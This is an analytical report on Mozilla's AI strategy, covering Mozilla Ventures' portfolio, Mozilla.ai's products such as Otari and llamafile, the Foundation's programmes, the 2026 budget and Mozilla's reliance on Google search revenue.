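# Mozilla Ventures, Mozilla.ai and Mozilla's AI strategy

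## Mozilla's organisations and the role planned for each in AI

Mozilla is a group of organisations headed by a US nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation, and best known for the Firefox web browser. Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai are sister organisations under the Foundation. Mozilla Ventures is a venture capital fund that buys minority stakes in young companies founded and run by other people. Mozilla.ai is a company that Mozilla created and controls, and it builds open-source artificial intelligence (AI) tools for software developers.

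Mozilla funds both Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai, but Mozilla.ai's money does not appear to have come from the venture fund. The launch announcement, *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), identifies the investor behind the initial $30 million only as "Mozilla". *Financing an Open Internet*, by the group's finance and operating chiefs, Muhlheim and Plohman, later listed that commitment separately from the fund's investments. By then, the fund had invested $12.7 million in 45 companies, less than half of what Mozilla had promised to Mozilla.ai.

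### Who owns what

The Foundation dates from 2003 and is the sole shareholder of several commercial subsidiaries, according to Mozilla's *Driving towards a double bottom line, through participation and choice* (2025). The largest is the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox and earns most of the group's revenue, chiefly from search companies. MZLA Technologies makes the email program Thunderbird. Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai bring the total to five organisations, including the Foundation. The businesses can pass their profits to the nonprofit, and Mozilla's *What we're building*, a chapter of the January 2026 annual report, presents this as the reason they can put the public interest first.

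Separate teams do the Foundation's two jobs. One runs charitable programmes, and the other, Mozilla.org, sets strategy for the whole group and decides where its capital goes. Mozilla has since changed its wording. On its 2026 leadership pages, it describes Mozilla.org as a nonprofit that "acts like an endowment" and the Foundation as the philanthropic and charitable arm. It is unclear whether the new wording reflects a change in legal ownership.

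A venture fund buys shares in young private companies, holds them for years, and makes money when a bigger company buys one of them or one lists on a stock exchange. Most of the companies return little, so a fund depends on a few large successes. The fund's managers choose the companies, using money from investors known as limited partners, who stay out of daily decisions and can lose no more than they put in. Most funds have many limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, but the first Mozilla Ventures fund has only Mozilla.

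The fund has no outside investors who could press its managers to put returns ahead of Mozilla's mission, or who would check their judgement because their own money was at stake. Each core organisation has its own board of directors, as Mozilla notes on its strategy wiki, but the fund's board overlaps heavily with the parent. Mozilla lists three directors: Mark Surman, Mozilla's president; Amy Keating, its chief operating officer; and Bob Lisbonne, a former venture capitalist who launched the original Mozilla project at Netscape and has long sat on a Mozilla board. Mohamed Nanabhay, the managing partner, is a former member of the Foundation's board.

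Mozilla often uses the phrase "open-source AI" for both open-weights models and AI that is open source in the strict sense. A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A developer who publishes an open-weights model lets anyone download those numbers, run the model and usually adapt it. The developer may keep the training data and code secret, in which case outsiders cannot see what the model learned from or rebuild it. Open-source AI in the strict sense comes with whatever others need to study, change and share the system.

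### From charitable programmes to a portfolio

Mozilla's focus on AI began in its charitable work. Surman (2024), in *Evolving Together*, dates it to 2019, when the Foundation moved most of its philanthropy and advocacy to "trustworthy AI". Mozilla uses this term for AI that respects users' agency and whose makers are accountable for what it does. Nanabhay, in *Backing bold ideas*, gives 2020. The difference may only reflect the time between the decision and the work that followed.

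Mozilla's leaders began planning a wider transformation in mid-2021, and on 2 November 2022 they announced Mozilla Ventures in Lisbon with an initial $35 million. Mozilla (2022) said the fund would invest in companies during their first funding rounds if they had real commercial potential and their products advanced at least one value in the Mozilla Manifesto, the group's statement of principles for the internet. Trustworthy AI was one of the fund's three aims, alongside privacy and the decentralisation of digital power. The first three investments were in a medical-data company with AI in its name, the maker of an anti-harassment app and the maker of a password manager.

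Surman later wrote that Mozilla added the fund and Mozilla.ai as two organisations that could focus on trustworthy AI from the ground up. This is plainly right for Mozilla.ai, but it attributes some of Mozilla's later strategy to the fund's beginnings. The fund's launch announcement, which Mozilla published four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, describes a fund for a better internet in general.

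Mozilla.ai followed in March 2023. It planned to start with tools that make generative AI safer and more transparent, and recommendation systems that do not misinform people. One of its first directors was Navrina Singh of Credo AI, a company backed by Mozilla Ventures, so the two organisations had an early personal link, though their funding was separate. In 2024 Mozilla added an accelerator called Mozilla Builders, which gave open-source AI developers funding and mentoring without taking shares.

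By then the group had several AI efforts but no shared plan with numbers. Mozilla (2025) produced one in June 2025, a portfolio strategy for 2026 to 2028. It released a public version later that year, and the January 2026 annual report describes each organisation's work in the strategy's terms. Mozilla does not list Builders among the assets in the strategy.

### The three pillars

Mozilla wants to do for AI what Firefox did for the web in the early 2000s, when it broke Microsoft's near-monopoly on browsers and helped open standards spread. Mozilla divides the work into three "pillars", each with its own customers.

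The first is for developers, and here Mozilla.ai is to become a "focal point" of open-source AI. Mozilla argues that most developers find open models hard to use and lack a middle layer, the software that connects models, data and tools into a working application. It compares this gap to the one that Linux distributions filled in the 1990s by packaging separate pieces of free software into a system that people could install. Mozilla.ai is to build such a layer and look for ways to charge for it, while Mozilla looks for complementary investments.

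The fund contributes to this pillar through its stakes in more than ten open-source AI companies, which Mozilla counts among its key assets, along with Mozilla.ai and its own policy team. Mozilla also planned experiments with one of these companies, Flower, whose software trains a model across many separate machines without the data having to leave them. If training could be spread out this way, developers without giant data centres would have a better chance of competing.

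The second pillar, consumer products, belongs to the Mozilla Corporation and MZLA. Mozilla expects chat and voice interfaces to replace today's browsers and email programs, and search advertising to shrink as people take their questions to AI. About four-fifths of the group's revenue came from search, so this pillar serves Mozilla's financial survival as much as its principles.

The Foundation is responsible for the third pillar, public interest AI. This covers technology that markets neglect, such as Common Voice (volunteers' speech recordings in some 300 languages) and "sovereign AI" (systems that a government or community can own and control). In this area, Mozilla wants the Foundation to act less like a campaign group and more like a steward of shared infrastructure.

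Some later moves did not fit neatly into these divisions. In September 2026 Mozilla and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, announced a project to build a free software layer for running open models locally, with $5 million from Mozilla to start it. The project is both developer infrastructure and sovereign AI. The same month the Mozilla Data Collective (2026), a data-sharing platform that began as a Foundation project, announced that it had raised $5 million as a company.

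All three pillars of Mozilla's plan for "open source AI" depend heavily on open-weights models that other companies pay to train, and Mozilla can't control whether those companies keep releasing them. One threat listed in the strategy is that big technology companies and Chinese developers stop releasing open models and nobody else produces good ones. In that case, Mozilla writes, its strategy is "obsolete / outflanked".

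### What Mozilla wants from the fund

Mozilla classes Mozilla Ventures as one of its "core enablers", alongside the Mozilla.org team, rather than as a pillar. It gives the fund four tasks: to earn Mozilla a name as a responsible investor, to act as a "radar" for trends, talent and partners, to build a community of founders who share Mozilla's values, and in time to replenish and ideally enlarge the group's reserves.

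The fund's link to the rest of Mozilla's AI plan is its radar task. An investor who meets hundreds of startups learns early what developers want and which teams are good, and a small stake gives it a continuing relationship with the few it picks. The fund can serve this purpose even if most of its companies fail. The founder community serves a similar purpose. According to Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment*, 50 founders from 30 of the fund's companies met at the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona in November 2025.

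Replenishing the reserves takes much longer. Mozilla allows 10 to 12 years per fund, so the first, which dates from 2022, would finish paying out between 2032 and 2034, four to six years after the strategy ends in 2028.

It is also unclear whether the fund will make the investments meant to complement Mozilla.ai. Under the strategy, the fund handles seed-stage companies, while a new central team handles the group's investments and overall direction. By January 2026 Mozilla had a new chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, whose initiatives were to include finding more projects and companies to invest in. A promising partner for Mozilla.ai could therefore get money from the fund, the central team or both, or the fund might find the company and someone else might invest in it. Mozilla has not specified in the strategy how the fund and the central team will divide this work.

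### The double bottom line and the side letters

Mozilla judges its investments by a "double bottom line" of advancing its mission and succeeding in the market. It claims 25 years of experience with the idea in *Investing in a rebel alliance*, another chapter of the January 2026 report. In the public version of its strategy, Mozilla specifies that the rule was implicit until 2025.

Mozilla Ventures had already been applying the double bottom line explicitly. Throughout its first fund, it made the Manifesto a formal part of each investment decision, so a company had to pass on values as well as commercial prospects. Mozilla calls the fund the "testing ground" for the double bottom line and credits it with influencing how the group now manages its own organisations. This is the clearest case in the strategy of the fund shaping its parent, but the fund can turn down a company whose values it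 dislikes and lose little. Its three years of screening startups offer limited practice for the Foundation's task of deciding what to do when mission and revenue conflict in products it already owns, such as Firefox and Thunderbird.

The fund's other innovation was using side letters, which Mozilla describes as "a lightweight tool for aligning with founders". A side letter is a short contract that an investor and a company sign alongside the main investment agreement. It can commit the company to specific actions, such as reporting once a year on how its product affects users' privacy or warning the investor before changing a software licence.

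"Lightweight" seems a fair description of the side letter, which binds only the parties who sign it. It cannot rewrite the company's charter or remove other shareholders' rights, and an investor whose average cheque is about $275,000 will rarely have enough votes to make up for that. A general promise to honour the Manifesto would be hard to enforce, because a court would look for a specific duty and a measurable loss. Side letters also commonly lapse when a company lists on a stock exchange or is acquired, which is when the pressure to drop a costly principle may be strongest. The details depend on the wording and on local law, and Mozilla's strategy does not give the terms.

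### The targets for 2028

Mozilla attached six measures to the double bottom line, three for mission and three for money.

| | Target | Baseline in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Every operating organisation has at least one flagship AI offering that advances the Manifesto, and tracks its impact | 40% |
| Mission | All products and programmes openly document how they aim to advance the Manifesto | 0% |
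| Mission | The community of developers, fellows, supporters and other contributors grows 10% a year | Not yet measured |
| Money | Revenue from sources other than search and Google grows 20% a year | About $90 million |
| Money | At least three organisations each earn more than $25 million a year from outside, royalties excluded | One |
| Money | Royalties and dividends paid to Mozilla.org grow 10% a year | $24 million |

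After three years of growth at the target rates, non-search revenue would reach roughly $156 million and the payments to Mozilla.org about $32 million. These financial targets are easier to check than the others. Mozilla itself judges what counts as "actively advancing the Manifesto", and an organisation could meet the first target by launching a single AI product that few people use.

None of the six targets sets a goal for the fund's investments. Mozilla excludes investment returns from its non-search revenue figure, and the $25 million test concerns its own organisations. Mozilla could therefore meet every target by 2028 whether the fund's startups succeeded or the fund lost most of its money.

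The January 2026 version of the framework partly fixes this. Under money, it adds a goal for the wider world, that more responsible technology companies succeed in the market, and the fund's companies could count towards that. On the mission side, Mozilla now wants all its products to offer trustworthy AI or "no AI at all", instead of wanting a flagship AI offering from every organisation. The new version suits Firefox users who don't want AI better than the old one did, and it doesn't include percentages.

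### From warning about AI to building it

In the pages on public interest AI, Mozilla writes that much of the Foundation's work and investment "has focused on the downsides and risks of technology", and that resources should shift towards building AI that serves a broader public. The Foundation's earlier work included the *Privacy Not Included* guide, which reviewed more than 2,000 consumer products and apps between 2017 and 2024, and the YouTube Regrets study, which used volunteers' data to show that the platform recommended extreme videos people had not asked for.

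Tax law limits this shift, because the Foundation's tax exemption depends on its charitable programmes. Mozilla notes that these programmes must stay in proportion to its growing investment returns. It can change what they do, but it cannot simply wind them down to pay for products.

The criticism concerns the Foundation's programmes, though it could seem to extend to the fund, which has backed companies whose business depends on the risks of AI. Nanabhay names Credo AI, Fiddler AI and Holistic AI as leaders in AI governance that the fund has backed. These companies do build things, selling software and services that help other businesses test, monitor and document their AI systems. The strategy also offers a reason to keep backing them, since Mozilla sees a growing tension between powerful AI and trustworthy AI and thinks that very few companies work on it. Mozilla's strategy wiki lists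 Fiddler AI under open-source AI, next to Hugging Face and Flower.

The strategy is more likely to affect Mozilla Ventures' future investments than its existing ones. When Mozilla lists the fund's strengths in the strategy, it includes open-source AI companies but doesn't mention governance companies. No rule tells the fund to stop investing in governance companies, but a manager who reads the list can tell that Mozilla hopes to see more open-source AI startups.

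All this is good evidence of what Mozilla's leaders intended in mid-2025, and fair evidence of weaknesses they had no reason to invent. They list a mixed record of turning ideas into results, and they concede in the strategy that Mozilla has so far backed other people's open-source AI without having much influence in the field itself. A year earlier, Surman had similarly written that Mozilla had no real AI product yet. But the plans don't show whether the planned radar has found anything, or whether Mozilla.ai has attracted developers as a focal point. Answering those questions requires the accounts and a record of what the fund bought and what Mozilla.ai built.

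## The money behind the fund, Mozilla.ai and the charitable programmes

Mozilla has promised $35 million to its venture fund and $30 million to Mozilla.ai. Together these sums are less than 5% of its reserves (savings and investments), which it valued at about $1.4 billion in January 2026. Most of the group's spending still goes to its established products, mainly Firefox, and most of its income still comes from search companies, above all Google.

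Nearly all the figures come from Mozilla. Outside auditors check its yearly accounts, but Mozilla's managers supply the breakdown by programme and the budget for 2026. The audited accounts and tax filing that Mozilla published with its January 2026 report cover 2024, so later figures come only from plans and announcements.

### What each part received

| | Sum | Share of $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
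| Mozilla Ventures, promised in 2022 | $35 million | 2.5% |
| Mozilla Ventures, invested by the 2024 annual report | $12.7 million | 0.9% |
| Mozilla.ai, promised in 2023 | $30 million | 2.1% |
| Foundation programmes, spent in 2023 | $26 million | 1.9% |

The shares would have been somewhat larger when Mozilla made the promises, since its assets have grown by $620 million since 2020.

The fund had invested 36% of its money in about two years. Venture fund managers draw on committed money as they find companies, and they usually hold some back for running costs and for later rounds in companies they have already backed, so the uninvested money isn't a sign of trouble. At the same pace, the remaining $22.3 million would last until about 2028.

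By January 2026 Mozilla counted more than 50 holdings, but it gave no new total in dollars. Multiplying 50 companies by the average cheque of $275,000 gives about $14 million, which is probably too low because it leaves out second investments in the same company. The fund has made at least one of these, as it lists itself among the existing investors who joined a $30 million round for Fiddler, one of its AI governance companies. That round was more than twice what the fund had put into all 45 companies by 2024, though most of the money presumably came from other investors.

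Mozilla.ai's $30 million is about 109 times the fund's average cheque. If Mozilla.ai spent it all and failed, Mozilla would lose more than if all 45 of the fund's startups went bankrupt. But Mozilla can decide what Mozilla.ai builds, which it could not do with a small stake in another company.

Mozilla.ai had no revenue and was still recruiting and trying out projects when Muhlheim and Plohman described it in the 2024 annual report. It now offers two products, Otari and Octonous, on its home page, *We’re building a future where AI works for you*. Neither Mozilla nor Mozilla.ai appears to have published sales figures for them or announced any funding from Mozilla beyond the original $30 million.

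The Foundation's charitable programmes have cost more than either venture. Mozilla has spent $125 million on philanthropic programmes since 2020. In 2023 the Foundation spent $26 million on them, twice what the fund had invested since it began. Of the $26 million, $17.2 million went to "leadership development" (in practice, grants and fellowships), $6.2 million to "movement building" (campaigns and the Mozilla Festival) and $2.6 million to "agenda-setting" (research and getting it into public debate).

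How much of that counts as AI spending depends on how the term is defined. Muhlheim and Plohman connect all of the 2023 money to trustworthy AI, but the grants also supported people working on climate justice, public policy and art where these fields overlap with AI. Grants also differ from investments in that the Foundation does not expect its grants to be repaid, while the fund could make a profit on its $12.7 million or lose it all.

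### What the fund's stakes are worth

The fund paid $12.7 million for its holdings, but nobody outside Mozilla can work out from these figures what they are worth now. Shares in a private company have no daily market price, so investors usually estimate their value from the last funding round, but that estimate can be inaccurate. New investors often negotiate the right to be paid first if someone buys the company, which makes their shares worth more than older ones. Each round also reduces the percentage that earlier investors own unless they put in more money. To value the holdings properly, an outsider would need to know how much of each company the fund owns and on what terms.

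The group's consolidated accounts wouldn't show whether the fund has succeeded, even if they were more recent. If the fund's stakes had tripled in value, the gain would be about $25 million, or less than 2% of the reserves, and an ordinary year on the stock and bond markets could easily hide it. Cash from the sale of a company would be firmer evidence, but a fund that started in 2022 has had little time to produce much.

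Storyboard18's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (January 2026) reported that the fund was also seeking additional capital. Mozilla does not appear to have announced a result since. The search is probably for a second fund, because the first still had most of its money in 2024 and Mozilla's strategy refers to "Fund I". If outsiders invested, Mozilla could back more companies without drawing further on its reserves, and the fund would face outside scrutiny, which it has so far lacked.

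Even a much larger fund would be tiny next to the companies Mozilla hopes to counter. As of January 2026, OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion, according to figures from the data company PitchBook cited by Storyboard18. Those totals can only have grown since. OpenAI alone had raised more than 40 times Mozilla's entire reserves, and the fund's $35 million was about 0.04% of the two companies' combined total. The fund is too small to shift the balance of power in AI through money alone, so any influence it has must come from which companies it picks and what they go on to do.

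### The 2026 budget and the $1.4 billion

Mozilla expects to spend about $650 million across the group in 2026. About 80%, or $520 million, is for core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird. The other 20%, about $130 million, is for "expanding into trustworthy, open source AI".

The $130 million for AI covers the fund and Mozilla.ai, as well as AI products and features for consumers, tools for developers, and grants, fellowships and community programmes. Mozilla does not say how much goes to each. If the fund kept investing at its earlier pace of roughly $6 million a year, it would take about 5% of the AI money and 1% of Mozilla's whole budget. The fund's allocation for 2026 could be higher or lower.

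Several news reports gave a much larger figure. eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* said Mozilla "plans to deploy" all of its reserves, about $1.4 billion, on AI projects that share its mission. Slashdot's *Mozilla is Building an AI 'Rebel Alliance' To Take on Industry Heavweights* also said Mozilla was deploying the reserves to fund AI startups. Both drew on a CNBC article. Mozilla Ventures reposted CNBC's wording on its blog, which probably added to the confusion.

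Mozilla says it is "focusing our ~$1.4B in reserves, our brand and our people power" on shifting the balance of power in AI. That wording does not commit it to spending the principal. It could live off the returns, or keep the reserves as a cushion while it takes risks.

The budget also suggests that Mozilla is not about to spend all its savings. At $130 million a year, the AI share would take nearly 11 years to use up $1.4 billion, even if all of it came from savings. Much of it probably won't, because Mozilla reports $658.5 million in Firefox-related income for 2024, slightly more than its total planned spending for 2026. If that income continues, Mozilla could pay for the whole programme without spending the principal.

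Mozilla also now manages its reserves roughly as a university runs an endowment. Until the end of 2022, it kept them only in fixed-income securities that it could sell quickly, such as bonds. It then adopted a policy of earning a return above inflation while keeping enough cash available to survive bad years and seize opportunities, according to Muhlheim and Plohman. Many endowments pay out 4% or 5% a year, which would be $56 million to $70 million for Mozilla, but Mozilla has not announced a payout rate in its strategy or its January report.

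### Living on Google's money

An obvious objection to Mozilla's plan is that it wants to be a counterweight to big technology companies while depending on money from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. In its June 2025 strategy, Mozilla lists "overreliance on search" first among its weaknesses and puts search at about 85% of revenue in one place and 80% in another. The higher figure fits better with Mozilla's estimate of $90 million in revenue from other sources. Together they imply total revenue of about $600 million, including about $510 million from search.

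The AI ventures share this dependence. A diagram in Mozilla's 2024 annual report shows search and other revenue funding both Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai. The charitable programmes depend on this revenue indirectly. In 2023 the Foundation received $7.8 million in donations and grants and $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla companies, so about 70% of this income came from inside the group.

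A court could cut off much of the money. In the US government's case against Google for monopolising search, the trial judge declined to ban Google from paying companies that distribute its search engine. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that antitrust enforcers have asked the appeals court to reverse that part of the decision. Both sides wanted a quick hearing, on 9 December 2026 at the earliest, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

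Mozilla has taken Google's side on the payments. In a brief summarised in August by MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026), Mozilla urges the appeals court to uphold the judge's decision. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that Mozilla warns a ban on the payments could force it out of the browser market and argues that large technology companies would gain more power over the internet. In an earlier brief to the trial court, Mozilla warned that a ban could also harm its parent, the Foundation.

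Mozilla had a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger when it asked a court to protect its income, but it described the same dependence in its own strategy, where it had little to gain from exaggerating. The argument about power also has some merit. Firefox is one of the few widely used browsers with an engine that neither Google nor Apple controls, and people would have less choice if it disappeared.

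None of this is evidence that Google influences which startups the fund backs or what Mozilla.ai builds. Google is a customer of the Corporation and owns no part of it. But the payments clearly affect Mozilla's position in court, where it is defending an arrangement that also benefits the dominant search company. Mozilla's reliance on them also limits how freely it can use its savings. If search revenue stopped and Mozilla kept spending at its present rate, $1.4 billion would cover the gap for a little under three years. In practice Mozilla would cut costs, and the ventures that earn nothing would be natural places to start.

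Mozilla is trying to diversify. It has moved into advertising meant to preserve privacy, and Thunderbird's users gave $8.6 million in 2023. The strategy suggested subscriptions and products for businesses, and in October 2026 Mozilla introduced a version of its browser for organisations in *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* (2026). These steps are reasonable, but they start from a low base. If Mozilla meets its 2028 growth target, its non-search revenue of about $156 million would cover less than a quarter of a budget the size of 2026's. The fund can't close the gap by then either, because its returns may take a decade.

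### Is AI taking money from Firefox?

Firefox earns most of the money, so people who care mainly about the browser can object that Mozilla spends some of it on startups, grants and AI tools that do nothing for Firefox. The complaint has some force because Mozilla admits in its strategy that Firefox and Thunderbird are "widely viewed as outdated" and that the recent AI features fall far short of the modernisation the two products need.

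Mozilla replies that it reserves 80% of its spending for core products, and it repeats on the opening page of its January report, *Doing for AI what we did for the web*, that it continues to invest in Firefox and Thunderbird. The sums for the two ventures support this reply, since cancelling both would not transform the browser's budget. The full $65 million equals about a tenth of Mozilla's Firefox-related income for 2024 alone, and Mozilla is spreading the money over several years.

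The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is only a plan, and Mozilla doesn't say how much of the $520 million is for Firefox or how the share compares with earlier years. The boundary between the two parts of the budget is also unclear, since an AI feature in Firefox could count as spending on a core product or as part of the 20% for AI. Users who don't want the feature might not regard it as investment in their browser at all.

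Mozilla's recent history partly supports both sides. In 2023 the Corporation spent more on Firefox's speed and compatibility. It also funded a social app and virtual reality, and bought Fakespot, a shopping service, to build up its generative AI products. Revenue fell, costs rose, and operating profit dropped substantially. In its early 2024 restructuring, Mozilla closed the social and virtual reality businesses and trimmed products related to Firefox. Muhlheim and Plohman write that this was partly to make room for generative AI. So AI did compete for money inside the Corporation, but the businesses Mozilla closed to make room for it were other side ventures.

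User numbers might show whether Firefox is suffering, but Mozilla's are hard to compare. Mozilla reported 145 million monthly Firefox users in its June 2025 strategy and about 200 million in its January 2026 report. Firefox is unlikely to have grown that much in seven months, and the two counts may differ in whether they include phones.

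## What the fund, Mozilla.ai, the Foundation and Builders have done, and where they connect

Mozilla Ventures has backed more than 50 startups, and Mozilla.ai has gone from a research lab to a company with two products. Mozilla Builders provides the clearest links between Mozilla's AI efforts, because one of its projects moved to Mozilla.ai and another later appeared among the fund's startups. But no fund company appears to have said publicly that it uses Mozilla.ai's tools, and Mozilla.ai doesn't appear to have named a fund company as a supplier.

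### The fund's AI companies

Mozilla reported in January 2026 that the fund had invested in 10 new companies in 2025. Added to the 45 in the 2024 annual report, that makes about 55. The fund has since announced more investments, including one in Era, which makes software for AI gadgets, but it has not announced a new total.

Mozilla Ventures doesn't appear to have announced any failures or exits (sales or stock market listings) among its companies. Some have probably closed, since young startups often do, and a fund has little reason to publicize closures.

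Several of the AI companies help other businesses manage the risks of their AI. Credo AI sells software for checking AI systems against laws and a company's own rules. Fiddler monitors models that a business is already using, so that staff notice when the answers get worse. Holistic AI works in the same market, and Armilla AI offers insurance for AI. Trail's software helps companies document and manage their AI projects. Nanabhay classes Trail as technical infrastructure, though it could just as well count as governance.

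A newer company, Galtea, tests AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Mozilla Ventures learnt about its work during a 2025 visit to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, the kind of scouting that Mozilla's "radar" idea involves.

All of these companies can succeed even if open-source AI does not. A bank that uses a closed model from OpenAI still has to monitor it, and may need to monitor it more closely than a bank that can inspect its own model. The companies may therefore make AI more trustworthy without making the market less concentrated.

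The fund's investments in open models and tools bear more directly on concentration. Nous Research develops open models, and Oumi makes tools that let other people train and test their own. Probabl is a business built around scikit-learn, a free library that data scientists use for standard prediction tasks. Union.ai sells software for running long AI jobs, which might include preparing data, training a model and checking the results. The software builds on Flyte, an open-source program that now belongs to the Linux Foundation, so customers don't depend entirely on Union.ai. Flower's method of training across scattered machines has also produced a language model, Collective-1, which Mozilla Ventures publicised in April 2025.

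Lelapa AI and Pindo serve speakers of languages that large firms neglect. Lelapa builds African-language models that need relatively little computing power. Its data licence, which draws on Māori thinking about data, treats language data as cultural property and is meant to return some of the value to the communities that supplied it. Pindo, in Rwanda, worked with I&M Bank on a voice agent that lets customers bank by speaking Kinyarwanda or English. The bank offers the agent to its customers, which is better evidence of use than a funding round.

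Three of the five 2025 investments that Mozilla names (Oumi, Jozu and Union.ai) are in open-source tools. That matches the emphasis of the June 2025 strategy, although some of the deals may predate it. The fund also invested in Galtea, so it still seems interested in companies that check other people's AI.

### Mozilla.ai under two leaders

Moez Draief, an academic who had also worked at Capgemini and Huawei, led Mozilla.ai when it launched in 2023, according to BigDATAwire's *Mozilla.ai Launches with $30M to Build Trustworthy AI*. The company seems to have dropped one of its original aims, recommendation systems, since neither of its current products recommends content.

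John Dickerson took over Mozilla.ai in March 2025. He had been a tenured professor at the University of Maryland and co-founded Arthur AI, which monitors the performance of AI systems. In SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), he described the original Mozilla.ai as "more of a pure R&D lab" and said his job was to turn it into a business with revenue and outside investors.

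By that August, Mozilla.ai had four main tools for developers. Lumigator helped them choose between models, Blueprints gave them templates for applications, any-agent gave them one interface to different agent systems, and any-llm did the same for language models. The current home page still lists Blueprints and any-llm, but not Lumigator or any-agent, which Mozilla had singled out in its January 2026 report. Young companies often drop products, but developers may hesitate to build on tools that Mozilla.ai could neglect within a year.

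Dickerson also planned a commercial product for office workers who don't write code. It would use Mozilla.ai's open-source components but would not be open source itself. Octonous closely matches that description. It carries out tasks across a user's connected apps and asks for approval before each action. Dickerson hoped to raise money from outside investors in early 2026, but Mozilla.ai doesn't appear to have announced a funding round.

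### Changing models without rewriting the application

Mozilla.ai's other product, Otari, is for companies that use several AI models. Dickerson (2026) argues in *The Control Layer* that such companies struggle to control their costs, and that a feature that costs $200 a month in testing can cost $20,000 once customers use it. He is promoting his own product, but the technical problem is real.

Model providers have different APIs, the rules a program follows to send a request and read the answer. If a company has written a customer-service program for OpenAI's API and wants to try a model that uses a different API, its developers may have to change every part of the program that sends requests, reads answers or handles errors.

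With any-llm, the developers write that part once. They add the library to their program and send all requests through it in a single format. A setting names the provider and the model. The library translates each request into the provider's format and converts the answer back, so the developers can switch providers by changing the setting and supplying a key for the new one.

Otari does a similar job as a gateway, a separate service between the program and the model providers. It accepts requests in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format, so a program written for either needs only a new web address, an Otari key and a model name. Otari passes each request to the right provider and records its cost. It can also block requests that exceed a budget or fail a safety check, and switch to another provider if the first fails.

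Neither tool makes the models interchangeable, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. A careful company would still retest its program before switching. Customers who use the gateway also depend on Otari, though they can reduce that dependence by running the open-source version on their own computers.

Using Otari doesn't necessarily mean using open-source AI either. The setup example on the product's home page, *Otari by Mozilla AI*, connects Anthropic's coding agent to one of Anthropic's closed models. Mozilla.ai also sells subscriptions for coding with open-weights models. The four it names (GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen) all come from Chinese developers, so this part of the business is vulnerable if such developers stop releasing their models, which Mozilla listed as a threat in its strategy.

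The self-hosted version of Otari is free. On the hosted version, Mozilla.ai charges a 4.5% fee when customers add money to their accounts, then bills usage at the provider's list price. Customers would have to add about $556 million a year for these fees alone to reach the $25 million a year in Mozilla's 2028 targets, so Mozilla.ai will probably have to rely more on subscriptions and contracts with large companies.

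Mozilla.ai doesn't appear to have published how many people or companies use Otari or any-llm. The closest figures to usage data come from an online hackathon it ran from 28 October to 11 November 2026. Rein (2026) reports in *What Devs Wilding Hackathon taught us about Otari* that 252 people registered and 98 submitted a project. One entrant built a tool that finds requests a company could move from expensive closed models to open-weights ones.

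Those numbers show that Mozilla.ai can interest a few hundred developers for two weeks. We can learn very little about adoption from them, because the contest was about building with Otari, and Rein does not report how many entrants kept using it or became paying customers. Rein also organised the event and works for Mozilla, so his verdict that it succeeded is not independent.

The hackathon reveals more about the state of the product. Entrants opened 165 issues (bug reports or requests for changes) and fixed some of the problems themselves. Before the fixes, Otari could undercount usage when an agent took several steps, let a single request exceed its spending limit, and let a request through when a safety check was inconclusive. These were serious faults because cost control and safety checks are among the main reasons to buy a gateway. They suggest that Otari was still immature in late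 2026.

### Mozilla Builders and llamafile

Mozilla Builders supported "local AI", meaning models that run on a person's computer or phone instead of in a company's data centre. Its accelerator drew nearly 200 applicants from 44 countries in 2024. According to Mozilla's *14 AI projects to watch*, the 14 winners each received up to $100,000 and mentoring. The winning projects included a language model for Swahili, a private photo library that users can search by content, and Open WebUI, a chat interface for local models, which already had more than 3 million downloads.

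Mozilla took no shares, so it would earn nothing from the grants even if one of these projects became a large business. But the accelerator was cheap. The 14 grants totaled at most $1.4 million, about the same as five average investments by the fund.

The accelerator seems to have run only once. The 12-week course ended with a demonstration day in December 2024. Hood (2025), who led Mozilla's open-source AI projects, was still presenting Builders at a developers' conference early the next year. Mozilla had invited people to apply for the next round, but in August 2026 the programme's website, Mozilla Builders' *Programs 2024*, listed nothing newer than the 2024 accelerator. Mozilla doesn't appear to have announced that it was closing the programme.

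Builders also sponsored projects that Mozilla sought out itself. The first was llamafile, led by the programmer Justine Tunney. Running a model locally usually means installing special software and downloading the weights. Llamafile combines the two into one file that runs on six operating systems without installation (Tunney, 2023, *Introducing llamafile*). The file also keeps working if the software around it changes, which helps people who need the same model to behave the same way years later.

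Mozilla.ai took over llamafile in late 2025. *llamafile Returns* describes how the company had already used the program in its own experiments, including one in which a local model graded other models' output. By then llamafile lacked newer features of llama.cpp, the open-source engine it depends on, and Mozilla.ai asked former users why they had moved to other tools.

Mozilla.ai then rebuilt llamafile's core from scratch. According to Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core*, the new version, 0.10.0, supports more recent models and can again use graphics chips, which run models much faster than ordinary processors. Llamafile is the best-documented project that one part of Mozilla has handed to another, since the same code passed from Builders to Mozilla.ai, which has kept working on it.

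### The Foundation's programmes

The Foundation mostly supports people and shared resources. Its fellowships fund individuals' work, and developers can use the Common Voice recordings to build speech recognition for languages that companies ignore. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported that the collection had more than 30,000 hours of speech from over a million people. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported more than half a million contributors, perhaps because they were counted differently.

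Generative AI made some volunteers less willing to give their recordings away. Common Voice had published its data for anyone to use, and communities began to ask who would profit when large AI companies used it. Some still wanted fully open data, while others wanted more control or payment.

The Foundation's Mozilla Data Collective is a platform where communities and institutions share data on terms they choose. It was the first social enterprise to come out of the Foundation's incubation of new organisations, and the Foundation committed $10 million to it. That is about four-fifths of what the fund had invested in all its startups by the 2024 annual report.

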